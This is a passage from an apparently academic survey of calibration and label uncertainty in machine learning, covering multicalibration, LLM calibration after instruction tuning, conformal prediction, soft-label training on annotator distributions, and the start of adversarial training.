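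If a model is miscalibrated, remapping its outputs can lower its loss. For example, if only 60% of the messages with a prediction of 0.70 are spam, changing those predictions to 0.60 lowers their mean squared error by 0.01. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that the largest reduction available from a gentle remapping of the outputs bounds a smoothed version of the calibration error from above and below. One can therefore test calibration by fitting such a remapping on one held-out set and checking whether it lowers the loss on another.

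### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups. In an example from Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, a hospital's risk score is right on average but may be too high for one group of patients and too low for another. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, express it through functions c(x, q) with values between −1 and 1. For every c in a chosen class, a model must satisfy

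| average of c(x, q(1|x)) × (y − q(1|x)) | ≤ γ.

If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is the group's share of the population times the model's average error on that group. For the model that outputs 0.5 everywhere, the half of the inputs with p(1|x) = 0.9 gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so this check finds the error that ordinary calibration missed. The forged letters give 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, which would pass at γ = 0.01, so a rare group needs a smaller γ.

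Minimising the loss does not always produce multicalibration. Błasiok and colleagues note that the best logistic regression need not even be calibrated. However, they prove a guarantee for neural networks with n nodes whose expected squared error is within ε of the lowest possible at that size. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, such networks satisfy the condition above with γ = √(α + ε) for every c that a network of k nodes can compute.

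If some c violates the condition, adding a multiple of c to the model's prediction lowers the squared error by more than γ². The corrected model is a network with about k more nodes, so the original can be nearly optimal for its size only if those extra nodes lower the best achievable error by more than α. That error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop this much at only a limited number of sizes. The proof extends to log loss.

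If k = 100 and ε is negligible, there can be up to 10,200 exceptional sizes when γ = 0.1, and about a million when γ = 0.01. The theorem is therefore informative only for networks much larger than those that define the groups. It also concerns expected loss, so it does not cover a network that has memorised its training labels. Błasiok and colleagues caution against concluding that optimising neural networks automatically makes them fair.

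If there are few enough groups to list, one can compute the ECE for each. Otherwise, one has to search for the group with the largest ECE. For some classes of groups, training a multicalibrated model is easier than checking a given one. Okoroafor proves that even approximating a given model's multicalibration error is NP-hard for these classes, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

The swap error is a stricter measure that is easier to estimate because it allows a different worst group for each predicted value. Estimating it takes two searches per predicted value, each an instance of ERM over the class of groups. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error means the ordinary error is also low, but the ordinary error may still be low when the swap error is high.

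### Language models before and after post-training

Developers rarely publish calibration results for their newest language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the available measurements are of open models.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models before and after instruction tuning, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The tuned models in this table answered in their usual chat format.

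| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The average ECE rose by 0.158, of which the chat format accounted for only 0.027. The tuned Gemma 3 4B's ECE is about that of a model that is certain of every answer and right 58% of the time. (The paper describes scoring all four options, which would give such a model an ECE of 0.21, so the published figures seem to cover only the chosen answer.) The tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the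 user's.

The same answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris", for example, counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

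Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by linking calibration to loss. If a base model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, it could lower its log loss by shifting probability away from its most likely answer. Training should find this improvement if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. Training that does not minimise log loss does not push the model towards this correction. In one family of Mistral models, the base version and a version fine-tuned on log loss were better calibrated than one further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs.

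The explanation also implies that a model should be poorly calibrated when it reasons step by step, because it cannot predict its answer before it starts. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

Post-training does not have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that using the model's own token-level confidence as a reward improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

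Nearly all of these questions have a single correct answer, so p(y|x) puts almost all its probability on that answer, and any spread in the model's answers reflects missing knowledge. A model that is right 68% of the time is therefore still far from p(y|x), even if it is calibrated. The results also don't show whether a model spreads its probability correctly when several answers are valid.

### Repeated inputs

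When an input has more than one held-out label, we can separate the model's error from the entropy of the labels. Suppose two recipients judge the same message independently, and the model predicts q. The gaps between label and prediction, y₁ − q and y₂ − q, each average p − q, where p is the true probability. Because the labels are independent, the product of the gaps averages (p − q)², with no contribution from label noise.

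The statistic that Lee and Barber use in their confidence interval extends this to any number of labels. An input with n labels, mean ȳ and sample variance s² contributes

(n − 1) × [ (ȳ − q)² − s²/n ].

Even for a perfect model, the squared gap between observed and predicted frequency is positive on average, because ȳ varies from sample to sample. Subtracting s²/n corrects for this variation. With two labels, the formula reduces to the product above.

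A single input gives almost no evidence about whether the prediction is right. If the labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0 and the prediction is 0.95, then ȳ = 0.75, the squared gap is 0.04 and s² = 0.25. The contribution is 3 × (0.04 − 0.0625) = −0.0675, which gives no sign of an error. But with a thousand inputs, each with four labels, a prediction of 0.95 and a true probability of 0.75, the expected total is 1,000 × 3 × 0.2² = 120. Lee and Barber's general bound limits the standard deviation of this total to about 35, and for these numbers it is about 11. If 0.95 were correct, the total would average zero with a standard deviation of about 2.

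The test also catches the calibrated model that outputs 0.5 everywhere, even if we don't know which inputs belong to which half. With two labels on each of 100 inputs, the expected total is 100 × 0.4² = 16. If 0.5 were correct, the total would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5.

However, the total does not identify the inputs on which the model is wrong, and it gives little weight to rare inputs. As long as an input is unlikely to repeat, its expected weight grows with the square of p(x), so an input that is ten times rarer counts about a hundredth as much. The labels must also be independent. If a database stores the same judgement twice, the two gaps are identical and their product is positive even for a perfect model.

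A random sample contains enough repeated inputs only if the effective support size is well below n². When there are too few repeats, Lee and Barber suggest grouping inputs into bins and studying the average label in each bin, but this hides differences within a bin. The alternative is to collect many labels for each input, as some test sets for ambiguous inputs do.

### Conformal prediction sets

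Conformal prediction uses a fitted model to produce a set of outputs that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The split version trains the model on part of the data and uses the rest to measure how badly it fits. For a classifier, the score of an output can be 1 − q(y|x), which is high when the model gives that output a low probability. With 999 held-out pairs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest of their scores. The prediction set for a new input contains every output whose score is at or below the threshold.

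If all 1,000 pairs come independently from the same distribution, the new pair's score is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model and any distribution, so good coverage is not evidence that the model is accurate. A poor fit leads to large prediction sets, but so do ambiguous inputs.

The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. With the filter that is wrong about forged letters, the threshold settles at 0.70 for large samples. Newsletters then get a set with both labels, which is always right, while forged letters get only "not spam", which is right 10% of the time. Overall coverage is 99.1%, well above the target, but in the fraud department, where half of the messages are forged, the same sets would cover only 55%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès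 and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals could meet the guarantee and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they covered older patients more than 95% of the time.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% at each input, but no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when inputs are continuous. The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book picks any input x and output y, then alters the true distribution slightly so that it produces exactly the pair (x, y) with probability one in a million. A sample of 10,000 contains this pair at most 1% of the time, so the method must behave almost identically under both distributions. But y is the only output that ever occurs at x under the altered distribution, so a method with the guarantee must include y in its prediction set for x at least 90% of the time. Making the alteration ever rarer shows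 that the same holds under the original distribution. Since y was arbitrary, the set must include every possible output at least 90% of the time, and for numerical outputs its expected length is infinite.

Barber and colleagues show that a milder requirement hardly helps. Intervals required to have 95% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population are essentially as wide as intervals with 99.5% coverage overall.

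Coverage can be achieved within each group on a fixed list by computing a separate threshold for each group. A 90% threshold requires at least nine held-out pairs from the group, which for forged letters means about 900 held-out messages. Forged letters would then get both labels. This restores coverage and shows that the model's confidence in "not spam" was unjustified, but it does not give a better probability.

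### Simulation from a known target

The check that takes the most computation repeats the whole training procedure on artificial data with known probabilities. One chooses a target distribution, samples as many pairs from it as the real data set contains, trains a new model in the same way and computes the KL divergence between the target and the model at each input. LeBrun and colleagues ran a test of this kind with an artificial language. They chose a target from the model family, which rules out approximation error.

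A variant that needs less computation keeps the fitted model and draws new labels from it for the held-out inputs. Repeating this many times shows what results each check would give if the model were exactly right. For the filter that is wrong about forged letters, the simulated log loss on 10,000 messages averages 0.608 nats with a standard deviation of 0.004. The real held-out loss would be about 0.626, more than four standard deviations higher. The model that outputs 0.5 everywhere would pass, because its simulated and real losses are both 0.693.

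A known target also lets us compare the checks on the same errors. The table below shows what each check would give on average with unlimited data. In the last row, the model gives each memorised label a probability of 0.99, and new recipients then judge the same texts. The last column is the repeated-input statistic per message, with two new labels for each.

| Error | Excess log loss | ECE | ECE in the worst group | Repeated inputs |
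|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 instead of 0.90 on the 1% of messages that are forged | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 everywhere when the truth is 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Memorised labels when the truth is 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Every check detects memorisation. A model that ignores a real difference between inputs can have an ECE of zero, but comparing its predictions with several labels for the same input reveals the error, even if nobody knows what the difference is. An error on a rare kind of input barely affects any of the averages, so finding it usually requires testing that kind separately.

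We can compute the excess log loss in the table only because we know the target distribution. On real data, we can measure only the difference in log loss between two models. Simulation also cannot show whether the training procedure would learn a feature of the real p(y|x) that the target lacks, such as a sharp dependence on one word.

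## Ambiguous inputs and training on label distributions

Most training sets keep one label per input, even when several people have judged it. Suppose ten people look at a blurred photograph, and six call it a cat and four a dog. Storing only "cat" discards the 60/40 split and makes the photograph indistinguishable in the data from one that all ten called a cat. The harm to the fitted probabilities depends on how the label is chosen. Drawing one of the ten answers at random leaves the training target unchanged on average, but taking the majority vote turns 60/40 into 100/0.

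### Sampled labels and majority votes

The gradient of the log loss on a label y is −∇ ln q(y|x), where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. If y is a random draw from p(y|x), the average gradient is

Σᵧ p(y|x) [ −∇ ln q(y|x) ] = ∇ [ −Σᵧ p(y|x) ln q(y|x) ].

The bracket on the right is the soft-label cross-entropy, the loss for training on the full distribution. The two sides are equal because p(y|x) does not depend on the parameters and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A sampled label therefore gives, on average, the same gradient as the full distribution.

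Single draws are much noisier, though. With two classes, the derivative with respect to the log-odds is q minus the target. The table shows this derivative for the blurred photograph when the model's current estimate for "cat" is 0.5.

| Target | Average gradient | Standard deviation | Average gradient is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled label | −0.1 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Share among five sampled labels | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
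| Full distribution | −0.1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| True majority label | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Training on the majority label pushes the estimate towards 1. A model at 0.99 has a KL divergence of 1.18 nats on this photograph. Collecting more votes makes the target worse, because the majority of a larger panel is more predictable. The average target is 0.60 with one vote (which is just a sampled label), 0.65 with three, 0.68 with five and 0.93 with 51. More photographs of the same kind don't help either, since their targets are distorted in the same way. The majority vote preserves the most likely class, so it can work well if only accuracy matters.

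The gradients are equal only on average over draws of the label. A data set contains one fixed draw per input, which a flexible network can memorise, as in the newsletter example. Memorising a soft label causes little error if enough people contributed to it. With 50 judgements and two classes, the label's expected KL divergence from the true distribution is about 1/(2 × 50) = 0.01 nats. Soft labels should therefore help most with networks that can memorise. A more restricted model has to give similar inputs similar predictions, so the noise in the sampled labels of those inputs averages out.

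### Whether sampled hard labels are biased

*Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a "quantized label" as a hard label sampled from the input's true soft label, and calls it "a biased approximation of the ground-truth soft-label". Under that definition the label is actually unbiased, because the average of the sampled labels, written as vectors of ones and zeros, is exactly the quantity being estimated, p(y|x). A label chosen by majority vote would be biased.

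Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They showed that the best way to gather training pairs under log loss is to sample labels from the distribution of labels people give, and that choosing the most common label is optimal only if it has probability 1.

Xie and colleagues' claim reflects a practical worry about overconfidence, and a network that memorises sampled labels will be overconfident. This overconfidence comes from the noise in a finite sample, so more inputs or early stopping can reduce it, but neither restores the 60/40 split once a majority vote has removed it from the labels.

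They made ambiguous training images by averaging two CIFAR photographs or combining patches from four, and drew each label at random in proportion to the source photographs' shares of the image. They then measured accuracy on ordinary, unmixed photographs, which doesn't test for bias. Their method treats images without a given class label as unlabelled for that class, instead of as counterexamples. Compared with ordinary log loss, it raised accuracy from 73.8% to 81.8% with averaged CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 22.9% to 40.3% with patches from CIFAR-100. These gains are large, but they don't show whether a 60/40 image would get a prediction near 0.60.

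The choice of loss can also introduce bias. Xie and colleagues use a randomised version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. Log loss is linear in the target, so averaging it over sampled labels gives the same result as using the full distribution. Because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is not linear in the target, the average of its ordinary version over sampled labels for a 60/40 image is lowest when the model predicts 0.66 for the more likely label, rather than 0.6.

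### Collecting, training and evaluating

Training on label distributions starts with choosing the annotators and the question they will answer, since these choices define y. Several annotators then judge each item independently. The simplest way to aggregate their answers is to take the fraction who chose each label, so six votes for "cat" and four for "dog" become 0.6 and 0.4.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected more information from each person by asking annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9 when labelling images of handwritten digits. The paper cites research showing that people are poor at stating numerical probabilities, and that people told to select all answers that apply often stop at the first plausible one. In one of the two weighting schemes, a "yes"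 counts 1 and an "unsure" counts 0.5, and each person's weights are scaled to sum to 1. Someone who answers "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 contributes 0.67 to the digit 1 and 0.33 to the digit 7. If a second person gives the same answer and four others choose only 1, the average is 0.89 for 1 and 0.11 for 7. These averages combine disagreement between people with each person's own doubt, so 0.11 is not quite the probability that a random person would answer 7 if allowed only one answer.

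Training then minimises the soft-label cross-entropy, with the annotators' frequencies p̂ in place of p:

loss on one item = −Σᵧ p̂(y|x) ln q(y|x).

Training on soft labels is a small change in most software, because only the target vector differs. Like label smoothing, soft labels keep the log-odds finite on ambiguous items (for a 60/40 split, the loss is lowest when the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41), but they don't soften every label by the same amount.

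For evaluation, one computes KL(p̂ ‖ q) on held-out items. This direction is preferable because the reverse, KL(q ‖ p̂), is infinite whenever the model gives some probability to a class that no annotator chose, which is common with small panels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason, claiming that with true shares p of 60, 30 and 10%, KL(q ‖ p) is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the first class. This is false for a model that can output any distribution, since certainty about the first class gives −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats, while matching the shares gives zero.

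Small panels also inflate KL(p̂ ‖ q). Suppose people's true shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and seven people judge each item. Even a model that outputs exactly these shares has an average measured KL divergence of 0.25 nats, because the shares among seven votes differ from the true ones. With 100 people per item, the average is about 0.015. Comparing two models on the same items cancels this noise on average, so the difference between them is easier to interpret than either value.

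### CIFAR-10H

The best-known data set of this kind is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues released in 2019. They asked 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify 200 photographs each from the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so people can reasonably disagree about what they show. Excluding 14 people who failed checks with obvious images left 511,400 judgements, about 51 per photograph.

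Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on these distributions and compared them with the same designs trained on the original single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar images, such as zebras under the label "horse". Log loss changed far more, falling from about 0.7 to 0.5 nats on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from about 2.9 to 1.8 on the less similar images. Confidence changed mostly on wrong answers, where the networks trained on the distributions were much less certain.

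In a second experiment, they took networks already trained on 50,000 ordinary photographs and fine-tuned them with different kinds of label. The table gives the cross-entropy with people's judgements on held-out photographs for three of the designs.

| Labels for fine-tuning | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Original single labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
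| One average distribution per class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| People's distribution for each image | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| A new label drawn from that distribution at each pass | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The last two rows agree to within 0.01 nats, as the equal expected gradients predict. Training ran for up to 150 passes and drew a new label for each photograph every time, so the labels gradually conveyed the whole distribution, which took 51 judgements to measure. The agreement therefore does not show that one judgement per photograph would have been enough. A direct test would fix one sampled label per photograph before training starts.

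The middle row matters for anyone who cannot collect several labels per item. Labels that reflected only how much cats resemble dogs in general gave part of the benefit, but the networks fitted people's judgements better when the labels reflected how doglike each particular cat was. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) applies the class-level approach to silicon wafers that have only one expert label each, deriving soft targets from similarities in shape between defect classes.

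### Soft labels against majority votes

Singh and colleagues tested soft labels on three data sets. ChaosNLI contains 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. POPQUORN has 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness on five levels by about seven people. CIFAR-10H-Hard consists of 1,103 photographs selected from CIFAR-10H, with widely varying levels of disagreement. For each data set, they trained a small network on top of a fixed, pretrained one, once with the annotators' distribution and once with the majority vote. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

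| Data set | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | KL, majority | KL, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.75% | 55.30% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.00% | 51.98% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 78.51% | 78.14% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The KL divergence fell on all three datasets, by 32% on CIFAR-10H-Hard and by 13% and 16% on the other two, and the differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. The average reduction is therefore 20%, although the abstract gives it as 32%. For POPQUORN the percentage probably understates the improvement, because a panel of seven adds much noise to both KL values. Accuracy rose clearly only on ChaosNLI.

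Soft labels also brought the model's uncertainty closer to people's. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the human judgements rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. Little of the remaining KL divergence of 0.319 comes from sampling noise in the annotations, which accounts for only about 0.01 nats with 100 votes and three classes.

The only baseline in this comparison is the majority vote, so the results don't cover data sets in which one person labelled each item. Unless they were later cleaned, those labels are samples from the distribution of human judgements, so their expected gradient is already correct. A third run with one randomly chosen judgement per item would have shown how much of the gain comes from a correct target and how much from less noise. The comparison also omits temperature scaling of the majority-vote model, which might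 have reduced its overconfidence.

A smaller study helps to isolate the effect of ambiguity. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch (2022) generated 15,000 images of coloured circles and ellipses, 60% of which were blends between classes. They knew the exact proportions of each blend, so the labels contained no human errors. Training on the proportions instead of the largest class raised accuracy from 82% to 91% and cut the KL divergence from 0.41 to 0.04 nats. On microscope images of mouse bone with about 15 judgements each, the KL divergence fell from 0.79 to 0.23, but those labels may reflect annotators' mistakes as well as ambiguity.

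Grossmann and colleagues suggest that accuracy improves because the model can treat clear and borderline images of the same class differently. Hard labels train the model to be equally certain about both, so part of its training goes into separating images that lie almost on the boundary.

### Separating corrected labels from soft labels

Collecting several judgements for each input provides a distribution over labels, and it can also change which class ranks first. If the original label was a mistake, even using only the majority of the new judgements will improve accuracy. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that Peterson and colleagues' comparison mixes these two effects, because its baseline used the original labels.

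They therefore trained one version of each network on the original labels, one on the new majority labels and one on the new soft labels. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of correcting the labels, and comparing the last two shows the effect of making them soft. The images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from a synthetic set in which a neural network had blended pairs of digits. Each image received about six judgements from a pool of 480 people.

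The human judges' majority label differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST digits and about 33% of the synthetic ones. According to the paper, the synthetic labels were sampled from the probabilities of an existing digit classifier. If the classifier gives two labels probabilities of 60% and 40%, the digit gets the less likely label 40% of the time, so many original labels would differ from the majority even if the classifier's probabilities matched people's exactly. With only six judges, the majority label for such an image is also uncertain.

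The evidence that the synthetic labels were wrong is stronger for images on which all annotators agreed. On these images, a small convolutional network, LeNet, chose people's answer 77.7% of the time after training on the synthetic labels, 92.5% after training on the new majority labels and 96.5% after training on soft labels. Most of the improvement came from correcting the labels rather than softening them. On synthetic images that divided the annotators, the figures were 56.3%, 60.7% and 65.1%, so correcting and softening the labels contributed equally. On MNIST, where few labels needed correcting, the gain was small and nearly all of it came from softening.

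The KL divergence from people's judgements shows a larger effect. These are the results for LeNet.

| Training labels | MNIST, people agreed | MNIST, people disagreed | Synthetic, people agreed | Synthetic, people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Soft | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Soft labels cut the divergence by about half or more beyond what correction achieved on images where people disagreed. They made almost no difference on the other images after the mistakes were corrected, as expected when the soft label is nearly the same as the hard one. An average over all images would have hidden this difference. Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used small networks and simple images, and they warn against assuming the same benefit for medical images or text.

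### More items or more labels per item

Someone who can pay for 10,000 judgements could label 10,000 items once or 1,000 items ten times. For estimating an average, such as the expected gradient or the overall rate of an answer, the variance with n items and m labels on each is

V_item/n + V_label/(nm).

Here V_item is the variance between items and V_label is the average variance of a single label within an item. If the total number of labels nm is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so the variance is lowest when each item gets one label. If half of all items have p(1|x) = 0.9 and the other half 0.3, V_item is 0.09 and V_label is 0.15. The standard error of the overall rate is then 0.005 with 10,000 items labelled once and 0.010 with 1,000 items labelled ten times.

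The answer changes if items themselves are expensive, as with scans of patients who have a rare disease. If obtaining an item costs a and each label costs b, the best number of labels per item is

m = √( (a/b) × (V_label/V_item) ).

When an item costs as much as 20 labels, the example gives √(20 × 0.15/0.09), or about six labels per item. When items are free, the formula gives less than one, so each item should get one label. A flexible network memorises the noise in each target, which favours more labels per item. Test items need at least two labels each regardless, for the repeated-input check.

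None of the experiments above held the total number of judgements fixed, so they don't settle the question. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six careful judgements per digit are enough for a clear gain and that 50 are not required. They did not test whether six do as well as 50, or whether six times as many digits with one label each would have done better.

One can also vary the number of labels from item to item. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H was in about 30% of the photographs. Collecting five judgements on all 10,000 photographs and 45 more on 3,000 of them would take 185,000 judgements, compared with 500,000 for 50 on every photograph. The right 3,000 are difficult to find from the first five judgements, because five people agree unanimously on 9% of photographs whose labels split 60/40 and on 59% of those that split 90/10.

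Collecting more votes only after a disagreement also biases the targets. Photographs with a true split of 90/10 would get an average target of 0.95 for the leading class, because targets from unanimous panels stay at 1 and only the others are corrected by further votes. Choosing the photographs by an earlier model's uncertainty avoids this bias, as long as that model was not trained on the same judgements.

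### Whether disagreement is signal or error

Singh and colleagues argue that for ambiguous data, the distribution of annotations is "the correct learning target, not a noisy estimate of it". They also make the stronger claim that ambiguous items have no single right answer. On the traditional view, each item has one correct label that annotators sometimes miss, and majority voting is a way to remove their errors. Even if Singh and colleagues are right, the observed frequencies are a noisy estimate of what a larger panel would answer, and with seven annotators the noise is considerable.

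Much of this dispute depends on what y is. In the spam filter, y is the recipient's verdict, so a 70 to 30 split among recipients is p(y|x) by definition. The same applies to a model that predicts whether readers will find a message polite. For a scan, however, y may be whether a tumour is malignant, and the share of doctors who say it is malignant is not the probability that it is. Pavlovic and colleagues give an example from MNIST, where someone asked to write a 7 may produce a digit that most people read as a 1. The label 7 is correct if y is the digit the writer intended, but 1 is the better answer if y is the digit readers see.

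When a question has one correct answer and annotators make independent errors, both the vote share and the majority vote are poor targets. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each of five annotators is right 70% of the time. Each extra vote for "yes" over "no" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7/0.3. Three "yes" votes out of five then give "yes" a probability of 0.70, four give 0.93 and five give 0.99. The vote shares are 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, and the majority vote gives 1 in all three cases. The calculation requires knowing how reliable the annotators are, and it fails if they share a misconception, which makes their errors dependent.

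Real data sets usually contain both ambiguity and mistakes. If annotators choose at random among ten classes 5% of the time, the correct class of an unambiguous image gets an average target of 0.955 instead of 1, exactly as with label smoothing at strength 0.05. One image's label distribution isn't enough to tell whether a rare vote was a slip. Including obvious images as checks helps to estimate how often annotators slip, and asking the same annotators again helps to separate stable differences of opinion from carelessness.

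Even a perfectly measured distribution describes only the people who answered. If one group calls a request polite 90% of the time and another group 30%, a panel with equal numbers of both gives 60%, which is wrong for both groups. Singh and colleagues cite the POPQUORN paper as evidence that demographic differences affect how people rate politeness. If the model's users differ from the panel, one can reweight the votes by group, or include the group in x and predict each group's answers separately.

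### Training language models on disagreement

Like a classifier, a language model can learn from annotator distributions by minimising cross-entropy on the answer options. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training favours those with higher rewards. They prompt a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to write a probability for each possible label. The reward is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between these probabilities and the annotators' frequencies. This distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A further factor, the entropy of the annotators' frequencies, is meant to give ambiguous items more influence.

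| Training on ChaosNLI | Jensen–Shannon distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the distribution | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with the ambiguity factor | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the distribution of people's labels. Training it to match that distribution improved both accuracy and fit. The gains over the majority reward were smaller on two emotion data sets. An earlier method came closer to people's distribution on one of the two parts of ChaosNLI, with a distance of 0.181 against 0.191, though it used a different model and set-up.

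The ambiguity factor probably contributes less than it appears to from the table. For each item, the training algorithm scores a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. All responses to an item share the same ambiguity (entropy) factor, so it multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation and almost completely cancels. It has a clear effect only on items where the annotators were unanimous, because it sets every reward to zero. The gain on ChaosNLI may therefore have another cause, such as variation between training runs. On GoEmotions, one of the emotion data sets, the factor worsened the distance from 0.449 to 0.465.

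This reward also needs several judgements per item. If one person labelled each 60/40 item, a model that predicted 0.60 would have an average distance of 0.54 from the recorded labels, while a model that gave the more common answer a probability of 1 would have an average distance of 0.40. Training on sampled labels with this reward would therefore teach the model to assign all the probability to one answer, whereas training with log loss would not.

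An example in the paper shows how wrong a prediction can still be after training. People's labels were 45% "entailment", 17% "neutral" and 38% "contradiction". The untrained model predicted "contradiction" with certainty. After training, it gave "neutral" a probability of 0.50 and "contradiction" 0.30. The prediction was suitably uncertain but favoured the label that the fewest people had chosen.

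Wu and colleagues tested only tasks with a short list of labels and left open-ended text to later work. An open-ended prompt has too many acceptable continuations for anyone to collect a distribution over all of them. Pretraining on log loss doesn't require that distribution, because each next token in the corpus is in effect a label sampled from what people write after that prefix. Fine-tuning on a single preferred answer per prompt is closer to taking a majority vote, since it removes the less popular answers from the target.

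## Adversarial training on worst-case inputs

Image classifiers trained by ERM often change their answer when an input changes slightly. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that an alteration too small for a person to notice can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Soft labels improve the training target at the inputs in the data set, but they do not prevent this. Importance weighting does not help either, because the altered images never occur in the training data. For each training input, adversarial training searches a set of allowed changes for the one that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the altered input.

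### The inner and outer steps

ERM minimises the average of −ln q(yᵢ|xᵢ) over the training pairs. The adversarial objective, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set beside it, is

min over q of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of [ −ln q(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ) ],

where Δ is the set of allowed changes. For images, a common choice lets each colour value move by up to 8/255 of its range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed training on altered inputs in 2014, and Madry and colleagues gave the method its min-max form in 2017.

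Training alternates between two steps. The inner step keeps the model fixed and changes the input. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves the input a short way in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. The outer step keeps the altered inputs fixed and updates the model's parameters, as ERM would on ordinary data.

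Each repetition of the inner step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three repetitions, which roughly quadruples the computation, and tested with up to 100. Even a long search may miss the worst change to a neural network's input. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a model can look more robust than it is.

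The label stays the same throughout, so the method assumes that no allowed change alters the right answer. Adding random noise to the inputs rests on a similar assumption, but adversarial training replaces the average over nearby inputs with the maximum. (Moving every input by a limited amount is also one way to define a set of distributions close to the data, which the next section generalises with Wasserstein ambiguity sets.)

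### A linear example

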